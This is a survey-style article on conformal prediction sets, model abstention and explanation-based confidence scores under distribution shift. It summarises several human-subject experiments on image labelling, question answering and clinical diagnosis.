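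For example, suppose six of the nine calibration cases are old, with a distance of 0.4, and three are recent, with a distance of 0.05. With equal weights, the possible loss of coverage is (6 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.05) ÷ 10 = 0.255, so the guarantee falls from 80% to about 54%. If the old cases each have a weight of 0.2, the possible loss is about 0.12 and the guarantee is 68%. Reducing their weight below about 0.17 would leave too little weight for a finite threshold, so every set would contain all the answers.

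The bound is useful for deciding which cases should count most. But the distances depend on the right answers in the target data, so a hospital without diagnoses cannot calculate them, and the radiologist would not know whether the "80%" on the screen means 80% or 54%.

Another option is to assume a limit on the size of the shift. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* credits a 2024 work with showing that ordinary, unweighted conformal prediction is robust to shifts of bounded size. In a simple version, a developer assumes that no event's probability differs by more than 10 percentage points between the source and target data. Coverage can then fall by at most 10 points, so a developer who needs 80% coverage calibrates for 90%. With the nine scores, this raises the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9. The limit is hard to choose. In the scanner example, the share of grainy images alone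 rose by 75 points, and calibrating for a shift of that size would put every answer in every set.

Hullman and colleagues also describe methods that adjust the threshold as the right answers come in, including one that Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021. This method keeps a running error allowance, which it lowers after each set that misses the right answer and raises slightly after each set that contains it. If the target miss rate is 20%, it might subtract 4 points after a miss and add 1 point after a success. One miss and four successes cancel out, so in the long run about one set in five misses, however the data change.

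This method needs no assumption about the kind of shift, but it needs the right answer after every case, or at least soon after. It suits forecasts of tomorrow's electricity demand better than X-rays, whose diagnoses may take weeks to confirm or never arrive. Misses can also be frequent for a while even when the long-run rate is right. After a sudden shift, many sets will miss before the allowed miss rate has fallen far enough, and a run of successes can raise it until the sets are too small for the next difficult patient.

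### Prediction sets on distorted photographs

All these methods aim at coverage, but a set also has to be useful to the person who reads it. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) tested this with shifted images in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. They recruited 600 Americans online, of whom 599 gave valid responses. Each person labelled 16 photographs from ImageNet, choosing among its thousand categories, such as "minivan", and earned $4 plus 25 cents for every correct label. Participants could search the whole list and choose labels that the program had not suggested.

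The researchers assigned about 150 people at random to each of four displays:

- no help from the classifier
- the classifier's best guess with its confidence score
- its ten best guesses with their confidence scores
- a conformal prediction set, with the labels in order of the classifier's confidence but without scores

They calibrated the sets on 25,000 undistorted photographs for 95% coverage. Their method, RAPS (regularized adaptive prediction sets), scores an answer mainly by adding the probabilities of all the answers the classifier ranks above it, with a penalty for low-ranked answers. The penalty keeps the sets small.

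They then distorted other photographs as strongly as their software allowed, using snow, frost and three kinds of blur. A photograph of a minivan keeps the same label when it is blurred, so this is a covariate shift. They did not weight the calibration cases, and coverage fell. For each distortion, the table shows how often each display would have included the right label over all 25,000 photographs.

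| Distortion | Best guess | Ten best guesses | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 98% | 96% |
| Defocus blur | 52% | 81% | 91% |
| Snow | 51% | 79% | 86% |
| Frost | 43% | 70% | 76% |
| Zoom blur | 38% | 66% | 73% |
| Glass blur | 29% | 55% | 72% |

Coverage fell below the promised 95% under every distortion, but the sets lost less coverage than the ten guesses did because they could grow. On photographs that were hard for the classifier, the median set had 15 labels without distortion and between 41 and 63 with it. Larger sets were therefore still a sign that something was wrong, even where the promised coverage did not hold.

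Twelve of each person's 16 photographs were distorted. The researchers had sorted them into easy and hard, and then by the size of the prediction set. A photograph was hard if the classifier gave the right label a probability below about one half. Here are the estimates from the researchers' statistical model of people's accuracy on the hard, distorted photographs.

| Hard, distorted photographs | No help | Best guess | Ten guesses | Prediction set |
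|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller sets (30 labels on average) | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Larger sets (91 labels on average) | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On the photographs with smaller sets, people who saw the set did best. The classifier's best guess was wrong on all ten of these photographs, so people who saw only that guess did worse than people without help. The ten guesses included the right label for six of the photographs, and the set included it for nine.

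On the photographs with larger sets, people did as well without help as with a set, and much worse with scored guesses. Zhang and colleagues suggest that withholding predictions on such images might be better. They could not explain why unaided people did so much better on these photographs than on those with smaller sets. Each group had only ten photographs, so a few recognisable objects could account for the difference.

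On easy distorted photographs, the order was reversed. All three displays always included the right label, and people chose it for 89.6% of photographs with one guess, 85.7% with ten and 79.5% with a set. A longer list only gave them more chances to choose wrongly. A hospital could not use this result to switch between displays, because the researchers needed the right answers to sort the photographs into easy and hard.

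Over all the distorted photographs, people were right on 63% with sets, 59% with either kind of scored guess, and 38% without help. The classifier alone was right on 52%. Sets therefore gained about 4 points over scored guesses, which Hullman and colleagues consider small for a setting that should favour sets. On undistorted photographs, accuracy was between 73% and 76% with the three displays, and lowest with sets.

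Even this gain may be overstated. Zhang and colleagues picked the photographs by hand, and the sets included the right label for 90% of the hard distorted ones and all of the easy ones, compared with 72% to 91% for the same distortions in general. The researchers say they do not know whether large sets would still help if coverage were lower.

The scored guesses, however, were at a disadvantage. Their confidence scores came from a classifier that was well calibrated on undistorted photographs, and nobody had corrected them for the distortions. The experiment therefore does not show how sets would compare with scores recalibrated for the shift. It also did not test explanations. Participants could see a typical photograph for each suggested label, but this illustrated the label and not the classifier's reasons for suggesting it.

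The distortions also made the photographs harder for people. A new X-ray scanner might confuse a classifier while leaving the image readable for a radiologist. Unaided judgment would then be more accurate than in this experiment, and a list of 30 possibilities would help less.

### Prediction sets on familiar data

The case for sets is stronger when the data have not shifted. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) gave each of 450 people one of three tasks: recognising objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in Reddit comments, or saying what kind of thing a highlighted name refers to. In each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set.

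The researchers set the error allowance so that the conformal sets and the lists of three answers would include the right answer about equally often, and they told people this rate. The conformal sets varied in length and were shorter on average, with 1.7 to 2.5 answers. People with conformal sets were more accurate than people with three answers in all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations (p = 0.01, 0.02 and 0.0008). On the Reddit comments, for example, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with three answers.

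Much of the benefit came from sets with a single answer. When Cresswell and colleagues deliberately lengthened the sets for the Reddit comments from 2.49 to 2.77 answers on average, people's accuracy fell to 56.9%. People did about as well as before on sets of any given length, but fewer sets had only one answer. This suggests that sets may help less on shifted data, where they grow longer. Sets also did not make people consistently faster. In two of the three tasks, the model's best guess was more accurate than people with any kind of help.

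The calibration and test cases came from the same source in every task, so the coverage rate shown to people was accurate. They chose an answer from the conformal set almost exactly as often as the stated rate: 95% of the time when it was 94%, 92% when it was 92%, and 99% when it was 98%. On familiar data this is appropriate reliance, at least on average. But suppose people did the same with a stated coverage of 95% on photographs with glass blur, where the real coverage was 72%. The right label would be missing from 28% of the sets, and people would choose an answer outside the set at most 5% of the time, so at least 23% of their answers would be wrong.

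People in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues showed some of this habit. On the distorted photographs, 48% of those given prediction sets took all their labels from the set, compared with 25% of those given ten guesses and 3% of those given one.

Cresswell and colleagues criticise an earlier study of prediction sets for choosing its images by hand, because hand-picked images are not exchangeable with the calibration cases, so the coverage guarantee no longer applies. The same objection applies to the photographs in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. So neither of the two experiments shows how well people perform with prediction sets on a random sample of shifted cases.

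### How a person should use a set

Hullman and colleagues ask how someone should use a set of possible answers. If a model gives a calibrated probability for every answer and the person has no information that the model lacks, the person can find the best choice by weighting each possible error by its probability. A set does not show which of its answers is most likely, so there is no single right way for someone who wants the best result on average to use it.

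Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 50% chance of pneumonia, a 33% chance of fluid and a 17% chance of a tumour. The radiologist then sees a set that contains fluid and tumour, with a stated coverage of 95%.

One radiologist might use the set to adjust her own judgment. She gives 95% to the answers in the set, divided in the same proportions as before, and the remaining 5% to pneumonia. That makes 63% for fluid and 32% for a tumour. Another might choose from the set, treating both answers as equally likely and pneumonia as impossible. A cautious radiologist might ignore the probabilities and choose the treatment whose worst result is least bad.

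These approaches can lead to different treatments. Suppose missing a tumour loses 1.5 points and missing fluid loses 1 point. The radiologist who checks her judgment treats for fluid, because the expected loss from missing a tumour (0.32 × 1.5 = 0.48) is less than the expected loss from missing fluid (0.63 × 1 = 0.63). The other two treat for a tumour. The cautious rule has the best theoretical support. Hullman and colleagues report a 2025 proof by Kiyani and colleagues that it is the best rule for someone who knows only the set and its coverage and wants to limit the worst likely loss, but a radiologist usually knows more than that.

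How useful a set is also depends on the person's skill. Ding and colleagues compare an imaginary expert, who always recognises the right answer when it is in the set, with an imaginary guesser, who picks from the set at random. With 90% coverage, the expert is right 90% of the time however large the set is, while the guesser is right about 3% of the time when the set has 30 answers. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, people who saw sets of about 30 labels with 90% coverage were right 45.1% of the time, roughly halfway between the two.

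Hullman and colleagues think that sets may be worth showing even when the guarantee fails, because their size still indicates how unsure the model is about one case compared with others. A set may also lead a doctor to consider possibilities that a single answer would not. Neither benefit depends on the stated coverage rate, but a radiologist who checks her judgment against the set relies on that rate. If the real coverage is 72% instead of 95%, she has all but ruled out pneumonia in the example even though its probability is 28% and not 5%.

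## Letting the model withhold its answer

Showing a conformal set that contains every possible answer is no more useful than showing no answer. With abstention, the model shows its answer only if its confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise leaves the decision to a person. The idea goes back at least to 1957, when C. K. Chow worked out when a character-recognition machine should give no answer.

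### The threshold and the error curve

The answer rate is the share of cases on which the model gives an answer. A lower threshold raises the answer rate, but usually also raises the error rate among the answers. Plotting the error rate against the answer rate for every possible threshold gives a curve, and a smaller area under it means a better method.

The best possible curve depends on the model's accuracy. A model that is right on 80% of images could answer 80% of them without error if its confidence ranked every right answer above every wrong one. If it answered 90% of the images, at least 10 of every 90 answers would be wrong. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) traces the gap between real models and this ideal to several causes: ambiguous cases, a model too simple for the task, a confidence score that ranks cases in the wrong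 order, small samples, and other causes, including distribution shift.

They also show that temperature scaling does little to close the distance, because it hardly changes how the cases rank by confidence. But it does change which cases pass a fixed threshold, which matters when the data shift. Suppose developers test a model on 1,000 images from the first hospital and choose a threshold of 90% because 5% of the model's answers are then wrong. At the second hospital, the model gives the same confidence scores but makes more mistakes.

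| Confidence | Images at each hospital | Wrong at the first hospital | Wrong at the second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 500 | 15 (3%) | 45 (9%) |
| 90% to 95% | 300 | 25 (8%) | 75 (25%) |
| Below 90% (withheld) | 200 | 60 (30%) | 80 (40%) |
| All 800 answers given | | 40 (5%) | 120 (15%) |

The answer rate is 80% at both hospitals, so the radiologist sees no more blank screens than before, although the error rate has tripled. Confidence still separates better answers from worse ones. With a threshold of 95%, the second hospital would have an error rate of 9% and an answer rate of 50%. But the hospital needs confirmed diagnoses to learn that it should raise the threshold, and with those it can also recalibrate the scores. The middle group's confidence would then be about 75%, so the old threshold of 90% would withhold its answers. Recalibration moves the threshold to a better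 point on the error curve without changing the curve.

Neither remedy would help at a hospital where the model gives 90% confidence to every image, because any threshold would show all the answers or none.

No method can guarantee calibrated scores on new data without labels or assumptions. Abstention does have one theoretical advantage here, because a model that may decline to answer does not need a correct score for every case. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) credits a 2020 framework called PQ learning with showing that abstention gets around the difficulty of learning under an arbitrary shift. But a model that withholds every answer also makes no errors, so such a guarantee is useful only if the model still answers reasonably often.

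### Predicting errors in question answering

Much of the research on abstention tests models on the kind of data they trained on. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) still described abstention under covariate shift as underexplored. In an early exception, *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020), Kamath, Jia and Liang trained the language model BERT on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages in which the answer is always a stretch of the passage. They tested it on SQuAD questions mixed with questions from one of five other collections, such as trivia or questions about news articles. BERT answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly, but only 18% to 48% of those in the other collections.

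BERT's confidence did not reflect this difference well. When it gave an answer a probability of 0.6, the answer was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time elsewhere. A threshold low enough to keep the good answers to familiar questions therefore also let through many bad answers to unfamiliar ones. Recalibration with a single curve cannot solve this, because answers with the same original score get the same new score, whether or not the question is familiar.

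Kamath and colleagues instead trained a second, much smaller model to predict whether BERT's answer was right. It used the length of the passage, the length of the answer and BERT's five highest probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 questions from one of the other collections, never the one used in the test. This imitates a developer who can foresee some unfamiliar inputs but not all. The table shows the answer rate each method reached at a given error rate, averaged over all 20 pairings of collections.

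| Method | Answer rate at 20% error | Answer rate at 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| BERT's own probability, after training on the extra collection too | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Error predictor trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Error predictor trained on SQuAD and the extra collection | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ordering of BERT's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

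The error predictor improved on BERT's own probability because it could reorder the answers. Passage length was important for this, as the answer rate at 20% error fell from 56.1% to 51.7% without it. Passages differ greatly in length between collections, so a long passage may have signaled an unfamiliar question.

The gain was larger when the extra collection resembled the test collection, as when both used snippets from web pages. No other collection helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The error predictor had almost no advantage when all the test questions came from a single source, because there was no mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions to separate. When Kamath and colleagues used questions from the test collection, training BERT on them worked better than training an error predictor.

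Averaging helped here as well. They ran BERT 30 times on each question with random parts of the network switched off, a cheap substitute for an ensemble, and averaged the probabilities. This raised the answer rate at 20% error to 57.5% without an error predictor and 60.0% with one. (An error predictor can also use features taken from explanations.)

### Abstention in language models

Today's chatbots often answer from what they learned in training, without a passage to consult. Developers can make them abstain either by adding a filter outside the model that withholds low-confidence answers or by training the model itself to reply "I don't know".

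It is easy to compare the two unfairly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first model gives a wrong answer to only 0.05% of all questions, compared with 8% for the second. But the second might do just as well if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers. They therefore compare methods at the same answer rate, where the error rate depends on only two things:

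error rate = (wrong answers at the start − net answers corrected − wrong answers withheld) ÷ answers given

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a filter withholds 20 answers, 16 of them wrong. The error rate on the remaining answers is (40 − 16) ÷ 80 = 30%. If further training corrects four of the remaining wrong answers, the error rate falls to 25%, although the choice of what to withhold has not improved.

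They applied this to TruthRL, a method that rewards a model for right answers, penalises it for wrong ones and gives nothing for abstaining. Over nine combinations of models and question sets, 84% of the answers TruthRL withheld would have been wrong. The figure was 59% for a filter based on the model's raw probabilities and 85% for one that sampled several answers to each question and measured how much their meaning varied. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from answering better. Training a model only for accuracy and then adding a filter gave an average error rate 1.5 percentage points below TruthRL's, although it did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons.

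A filter is also easier to adjust when the data change. A hospital or company can move its threshold at any time, whereas the answer rate of a model trained to abstain is largely fixed. Retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining barely changed how often it answered. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) also reports that when models were trained to abstain on questions about dates and periods, the ability was hard to transfer to other subjects.

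Filters have trouble with new questions too. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion weights, on 2,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 500 from NQ-Open, a collection of questions people typed into Google. After the model answered, they asked it whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "True" as the confidence score. They also trained a modified copy of the model as a checker, using 8,000 trivia answers marked right or wrong. They recalibrated both scores on another 500 trivia questions and applied them unchanged to NQ-Open.

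With calibrated scores and a threshold of 0.65, no more than about 35% of the answers shown should be wrong. The table gives the actual results.

| | Trivia: answer rate | Trivia: error rate | NQ-Open: answer rate | NQ-Open: error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's judgment of its own answer | 40.2% | 23.0% | 21.2% | 63.2% |
| Trained checker | 40.9% | 16.2% | 14.7% | 45.7% |

Both filters met their target on trivia but missed it on NQ-Open, just as the 90% threshold did in the hospital example. Here the answer rate did fall on the new questions, but by much less than it needed to. The checker separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model's own judgment did on both sets, with an AUC of 0.79 versus 0.65 on NQ-Open. When Terven and colleagues used the same 8,000 labels only to refit the model's own score, nothing improved, because refitting did not change the order of the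 answers.

They scored each result to fit the threshold, giving 0.35 points for a right answer, −0.65 for a wrong one, and 0 for a withheld one. On NQ-Open, both filters scored below zero, so withholding every answer would have been better. The failure is probably somewhat overstated, because the automatic grading accepted only answers that matched a reference list. A check of 150 responses found 40 right answers that the grading had marked wrong. After partial corrections, the checker's average score over two thresholds was −0.004, with a margin of error that included zero.

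### What people do with a blank screen

Researchers usually estimate the benefit of abstention without running an experiment on people, by combining the model's accuracy on the cases it answers with people's unaided accuracy on the rest. The 82.5% in the earlier radiologist example was calculated this way, with the radiologist following the model on its strong half and deciding alone on the weak half. The calculation assumes that people who see the model abstain will decide as they would have without a model.

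Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this with photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Wind or heat often triggers these cameras, so most of the pictures are empty, and an animal may be far away or camouflaged. The researchers used an ensemble of classifiers to detect whether an animal was present and a rule to pass about 1% of the pictures to a person. The ensemble was right on 57.7% of the pictures passed to a person and 97.8% of the rest.

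The researchers recruited 198 people online, explained the task and the AI to them, and gave them ten practice pictures. Each person then judged 80 pictures, 20 with each of four messages. The rule had passed on all 80, but nobody told the participants this. The researchers chose the pictures so that the AI was right on exactly half. The accuracy figures for the last two messages in the table are calculated from the averages in the paper.

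| Message with the picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI model deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56.5% |
| The AI deferred, and its prediction | about 59% |

The assumption was wrong, but in a favourable direction. Telling people only that the AI had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 points (p < 0.001). Bondi and colleagues suggest that people took the message as a sign that the picture was difficult and concentrated harder, but they did not measure how long people spent on each picture.

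Showing the prediction lowered accuracy. Without the deferral message, a prediction raised people's accuracy by 5.1 points on pictures the AI got right but lowered it by 8.7 points on pictures the AI got wrong. The same pictures seem to have been hard for both people and the AI. Most people already answered correctly on the pictures the AI got right, so the prediction could help only a little. On the pictures it got wrong, people were close to guessing, and unsure people were more likely to adopt the AI's answer.

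This overlap is a problem for the usual calculation even if the message has no effect. Averaged over the two messages that did not reveal the AI's prediction, people got 66% of the pictures right where the AI was right, and only about 50% where it was wrong. A radiologist who is right on 75% of all images may do much worse on the ones where the model withholds its answer. Bondi and colleagues do not expect their exact results to hold for other tasks or for experts. Two experts on the Serengeti pictures also did better with the deferral message, though the pattern across the four messages differed slightly.

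### Clinicians and missing predictions

A study of clinicians found a less favourable effect. In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners in nine American states to find the cause of severe breathing trouble in hospital patients. The three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term narrowing of the airways), and a patient can have any combination of them. For each patient, clinicians read the history, test results and chest X-ray, rated how likely each cause was, and chose among antibiotics, diuretics and steroids, the standard treatments for the three conditions.

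The researchers prepared 45 cases from real patients, and each clinician saw nine. The first three had no AI predictions. For the other six, a model trained on X-rays and patient records gave a score from 0 to 100 for each of the three conditions. The researchers picked out 28 of the model's 135 predictions, and only 10% of those 28 were right. One group of 125 clinicians saw all the predictions. The other 134 saw "the model defers to you" in place of those 28, after answering a question to confirm that they understood the message. Both groups saw the remaining 107 predictions, 91% of which were right.

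The table shows the results for the 28 mostly wrong predictions, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| False alarms, among patients without the condition | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Missed diagnoses, among patients with the condition | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
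| Unnecessary treatments, among patients without the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments, among patients with the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

(The paper also gives a second set of figures for correct diagnoses, 66%, 56% and 64%, with the same pattern.)

Wrong predictions lowered the accuracy of both diagnosis and treatment. Withholding them restored 9 of the 10 percentage points lost in diagnosis, but only 5 of the 12 lost in treatment. Clinicians who saw that the model had deferred gave fewer unnecessary treatments than those who saw the wrong predictions, but missed just as many necessary ones. Compared with no AI, deferral increased missed treatments by a statistically significant 11 percentage points, or about a third. The rise in missed diagnoses, from 39% to 46%, and the fall in correct treatment decisions, from 62% to 55%, were not statistically significant.

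Jabbour and colleagues offer three possible reasons. Clinicians may have read the deferral as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though a question had checked their understanding. They may have given more weight to the conditions for which they did see a score, because these came to mind more easily. For example, a clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and none for pneumonia may easily settle on heart failure. Finally, the deferral may have led them to overthink the case. They rated cases with withheld predictions as slightly harder (1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.17 without AI).

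Participants in the Serengeti experiment answered a single question about each picture, so none of them saw an AI assessment with some answers shown and others withheld. That may explain why the deferral message helped in one study and not in the other. Bondi and colleagues also measured overall accuracy, not how often people overlooked an animal, so they could have missed a similar change in the kind of mistake people made.

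Clinicians who had used such tools before seemed less affected. The table labels these 78 clinicians "experienced" and the other 181 "new".

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed treatments, experienced | 35% | 38% | 37% |
| Missed treatments, new | 30% | 43% | 43% |
| Correct treatment decisions, experienced | 61% | 52% | 61% |
| Correct treatment decisions, new | 64% | 52% | 55% |

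Withholding predictions raised missed treatments by 13 points among clinicians new to these tools and by 2 points among experienced ones. The gap was much smaller for missed diagnoses (8 points versus 5). The researchers did not test these differences for significance, and the groups were too small for firm conclusions. Experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, and the survey asked about decision-support tools in general, including those that don't use AI. The results are compatible with the idea that practice teaches people to treat a deferral as neutral, but they do not establish it.

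Two features of the design limit how far one can trust the comparison with no AI. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or haste may account for some of the later mistakes. The researchers also chose by hand which predictions to withhold, which made the abstention far more accurate than any threshold would be on shifted data. A real model at a new hospital would still display many of its wrong predictions, and these would do the harm shown in the middle column.

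### What abstention saves and what it costs

In the hospital example, 200 of the 1,000 answers would be wrong if the radiologist at the second hospital followed the model every time. If she instead reads the 200 images on which the model withholds its answer, and is right on 75% of them, she makes 50 mistakes where the model would have made 80. The total falls to 170, so 200 extra readings prevent 30 errors. If her accuracy on these images drops by 7 points, as the clinicians' treatment decisions did, the readings prevent 16. If she is right on only 60% of them, she does no better than the model and the readings prevent none. Abstention does not affect the other 120 errors, which are in the answers the model did show.

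An explanation could help her catch some of these 120, for example when a heat map highlights a chest drain. But she still sees the wrong answer while she decides, and both experiments show how easily a wrong answer misleads people. Abstention removes the answer, which protects people even if they would not have spotted the mistake. On one group of hard images in the experiment with distorted photographs, people also did better alone than with the classifier's scored guesses.

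The drawback is that the radiologist doesn't learn whether the image was blurred, the scanner was unfamiliar or the model had scored two diseases about equally, so she has to start from the beginning. She also learns nothing about the model's tendencies that would help her with the next image, whereas a series of heat maps that all highlight the same drain might show her that the model is relying on it.

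Showing a heat map while withholding the answer would partly defeat the purpose. A map of the evidence for pneumonia reveals that the model was considering pneumonia, and in the Serengeti experiment, adding the AI's prediction to the deferral message lowered people's accuracy by about 3 points. A message could explain why the answer was withheld without revealing it, for instance by saying that the image looks unlike those the model was trained on, but neither experiment tested this.

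## Feeding explanations into the confidence score

In the earlier example where the radiologist reached 82.5% accuracy by following the model only on the half of cases where it was strong, a heat map helped only if she noticed the chest drain. A program could read the map for her. It would learn from past cases that answers based on the drain are often wrong and lower the confidence score for such answers, and the radiologist would see only that score.

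Unlike temperature scaling, such a program can give different scores to two images that had the same original score, so it can improve discrimination as well as the level of confidence. Ye and Durrett (2021) tried this with text in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*

### From highlighted words to a score

They trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on SQuAD, the collection of questions about Wikipedia passages that Kamath and colleagues had used. One of their test sets was an adversarial version of SQuAD, in which other researchers had added a misleading sentence to each passage. Suppose the question is "In what year did Lake Anna open to visitors?" The passage says 1978, but the added sentence is "Lake Bertha opened to visitors in 1962." A model that matches the phrase and ignores the lake's name will answer 1962.

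The method begins with a feature attribution for each word. LIME, a common technique for this, makes 2,048 copies of the question and passage with different words masked and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

model's output ≈ φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is masked, so φᵢ estimates how much the word supports the model's answer. LIME gives the most weight to copies close to the original. SHAP can fit the same formula but gives the most weight to copies in which very few or nearly all words are present.

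A program can't learn much from the attribution of "Anna", because other questions are about other things. Ye and Durrett therefore label each word with its part of speech and its segment (question, passage or answer) and add up the attributions in each group. For the invented question, the sums might look like this.

| Words in the question | Model answers 1978 | Model answers 1962 |
|---|---|---|
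| Proper nouns (Lake, Anna) | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Verbs (did, open) | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Other nouns (year, visitors) | 0.15 | 0.30 |

With 25 parts of speech and three segments, each question yields 78 sums of attributions over groups of words. The method adds 78 features that describe the same groups without the attributions, and seven features from the error predictor of Kamath and colleagues, including the model's five highest probabilities. A random forest, which combines several hundred decision trees, learns from 500 labelled target questions to predict whether the model's answer is right. Its output replaces the model's confidence.

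### Results on new data

Ye and Durrett moved the model from SQuAD to the adversarial questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. They scored answers by F1, which measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. The model's average F1 was 92.2 on SQuAD but between 62 and 68 on the other three datasets.

Each method's score is the area under a curve that plots the average F1 of the answers given against the answer rate, so higher is better. On the adversarial set, withholding answers at random would score 68, and no ordering of the answers could score more than about 94. The table shows averages over 20 random choices of the 500 training questions.

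| Source of the confidence score | Adversarial SQuAD | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 70.9 | 76.7 | 75.7 |
| Kamath and colleagues' seven features | 76.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| Those and the word groups, without attributions | 77.4 | 77.6 | 76.6 |
| The same with SHAP attributions | 82.9 | 78.2 | 77.8 |
| The same with LIME attributions | 83.9 | 78.7 | 78.2 |

On the adversarial questions, the model's probability ranked the answers barely better than chance, and adding the attributions to the other features improved the result by more than 6 points. When the model answered only 25% of the questions, the average F1 was 92.3 with LIME, 82.9 with the word groups alone and 72.4 with the model's probability. The most important feature was the attribution to proper nouns in the question, as expected, since the added sentence usually contains the wrong name.

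On the other two datasets, the attributions added only 1 to 2 points, but the gains were consistent, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.4 over the 20 trials. The model's own probability was the most important feature on both datasets.

In a second set of tests, Ye and Durrett took a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another and applied it to two related yes-or-no tasks. The model was right 50.5% of the time when deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and 57.0% of the time when deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. A random forest that used only the model's probabilities reached 56.7% on the first task and 71.5% on the second. Adding the word groups raised this to 74.0% and 71.8%. Adding LIME attributions as well gained only another 1 to 2 points, for 75.0% and 73.6%. Most of the improvement came from the word groups on the first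 task and from better use of the model's probabilities on the second. On a yes-or-no task, predicting whether the model is wrong is the same as answering the question, so the random forest had in effect learned the new tasks itself.

Another possible use for the 500 labelled questions is to train the model further, which is called fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model's own probability gave an area of 92.7 on the adversarial set and 82.5 on HotpotQA, well above the 83.9 and 78.2 from LIME. On TriviaQA it gave 77.6, slightly below LIME's 78.7. Fine-tuning also did better on both yes-or-no tasks, with an accuracy of about 80%. A hospital that can retrain its model should probably use its labels for that, while the error predictor is for a customer who can run the model but not change it.

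### Two ways to read the result

Supporters of explanations can take the result as evidence that attributions contain information about errors that raw confidence lacks. The comparison with word groups alone makes this fairly convincing, because it shows that the random forest did more than learn which kinds of question are hard.

Supporters of better confidence scores would emphasize that nobody had to look at the highlighted words. If a heat map is meant to warn the radiologist that an answer is unreliable, a program can read the map and give the warning as a number. Ye and Durrett describe their method as imitating how a person would judge a prediction from its explanation, but they did not test whether people would do as well.

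Both readings are compatible with the earlier proof that an ideal decision-maker gains nothing from an explanation. The raw confidence comes from a single run of the model, while the attributions summarise 2,048 extra runs that show how its answer depends on each part of the input. The result could equally be called a better uncertainty estimate. Ensembles also get more information from extra computation, as does averaging repeated runs of BERT, the method Kamath and colleagues used. Ye and Durrett left out the repeated runs because they assumed no access to the model's internals, so their experiment does not show whether attributions would add anything to a good ensemble.

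### How many labels, and from where

With 100 labelled questions instead of 500, the method using LIME still did better than the model's own probability, with an area of 78.7 on the adversarial set, 77.2 on TriviaQA and 76.5 on HotpotQA. Without attributions, the error predictors did worse than the model's own probability on TriviaQA and HotpotQA.

Training the predictor on labels from the wrong data can make the confidence score worse. A predictor trained on the adversarial questions gave an area of 71.4 on HotpotQA, compared with 75.7 for the model's own probability, presumably because the random forest had learned to detect one particular trick. Between TriviaQA and HotpotQA, the predictor gained just over 1 point in each direction.

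The results were better in a mixed test like the one Kamath and colleagues used. The predictor learned from SQuAD questions and one shifted dataset, and the test combined SQuAD with a different shifted dataset. LIME gave the largest area for every pair of shifted datasets, 0.5 to 6.6 points above the same features without attributions. Half of the test questions were similar to ones the predictor had learned from, so this does not contradict the failures on unfamiliar data alone.

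The largest gain comes from an artificial trick that a proper-noun check is well suited to catch, and data shifts at a real hospital may not show such a clear sign. An X-ray version would also need software that labels regions of the image as lung, drain or bone, as a grammar program labels words. Running the model thousands of times per case is expensive, especially for a customer who pays for each run.

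### Attributions from newer language models

Several later methods apply the same idea to models that generate text. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) describes a classifier that uses attributions to detect invented translations. Li, Hu and Chen (2022), in *Calibration Meets Explanation*, lower a model's confidence when its attributions do not clearly favour an answer. They report that this reduced ECE in every setting they tested, and that adding temperature scaling reduced it further.

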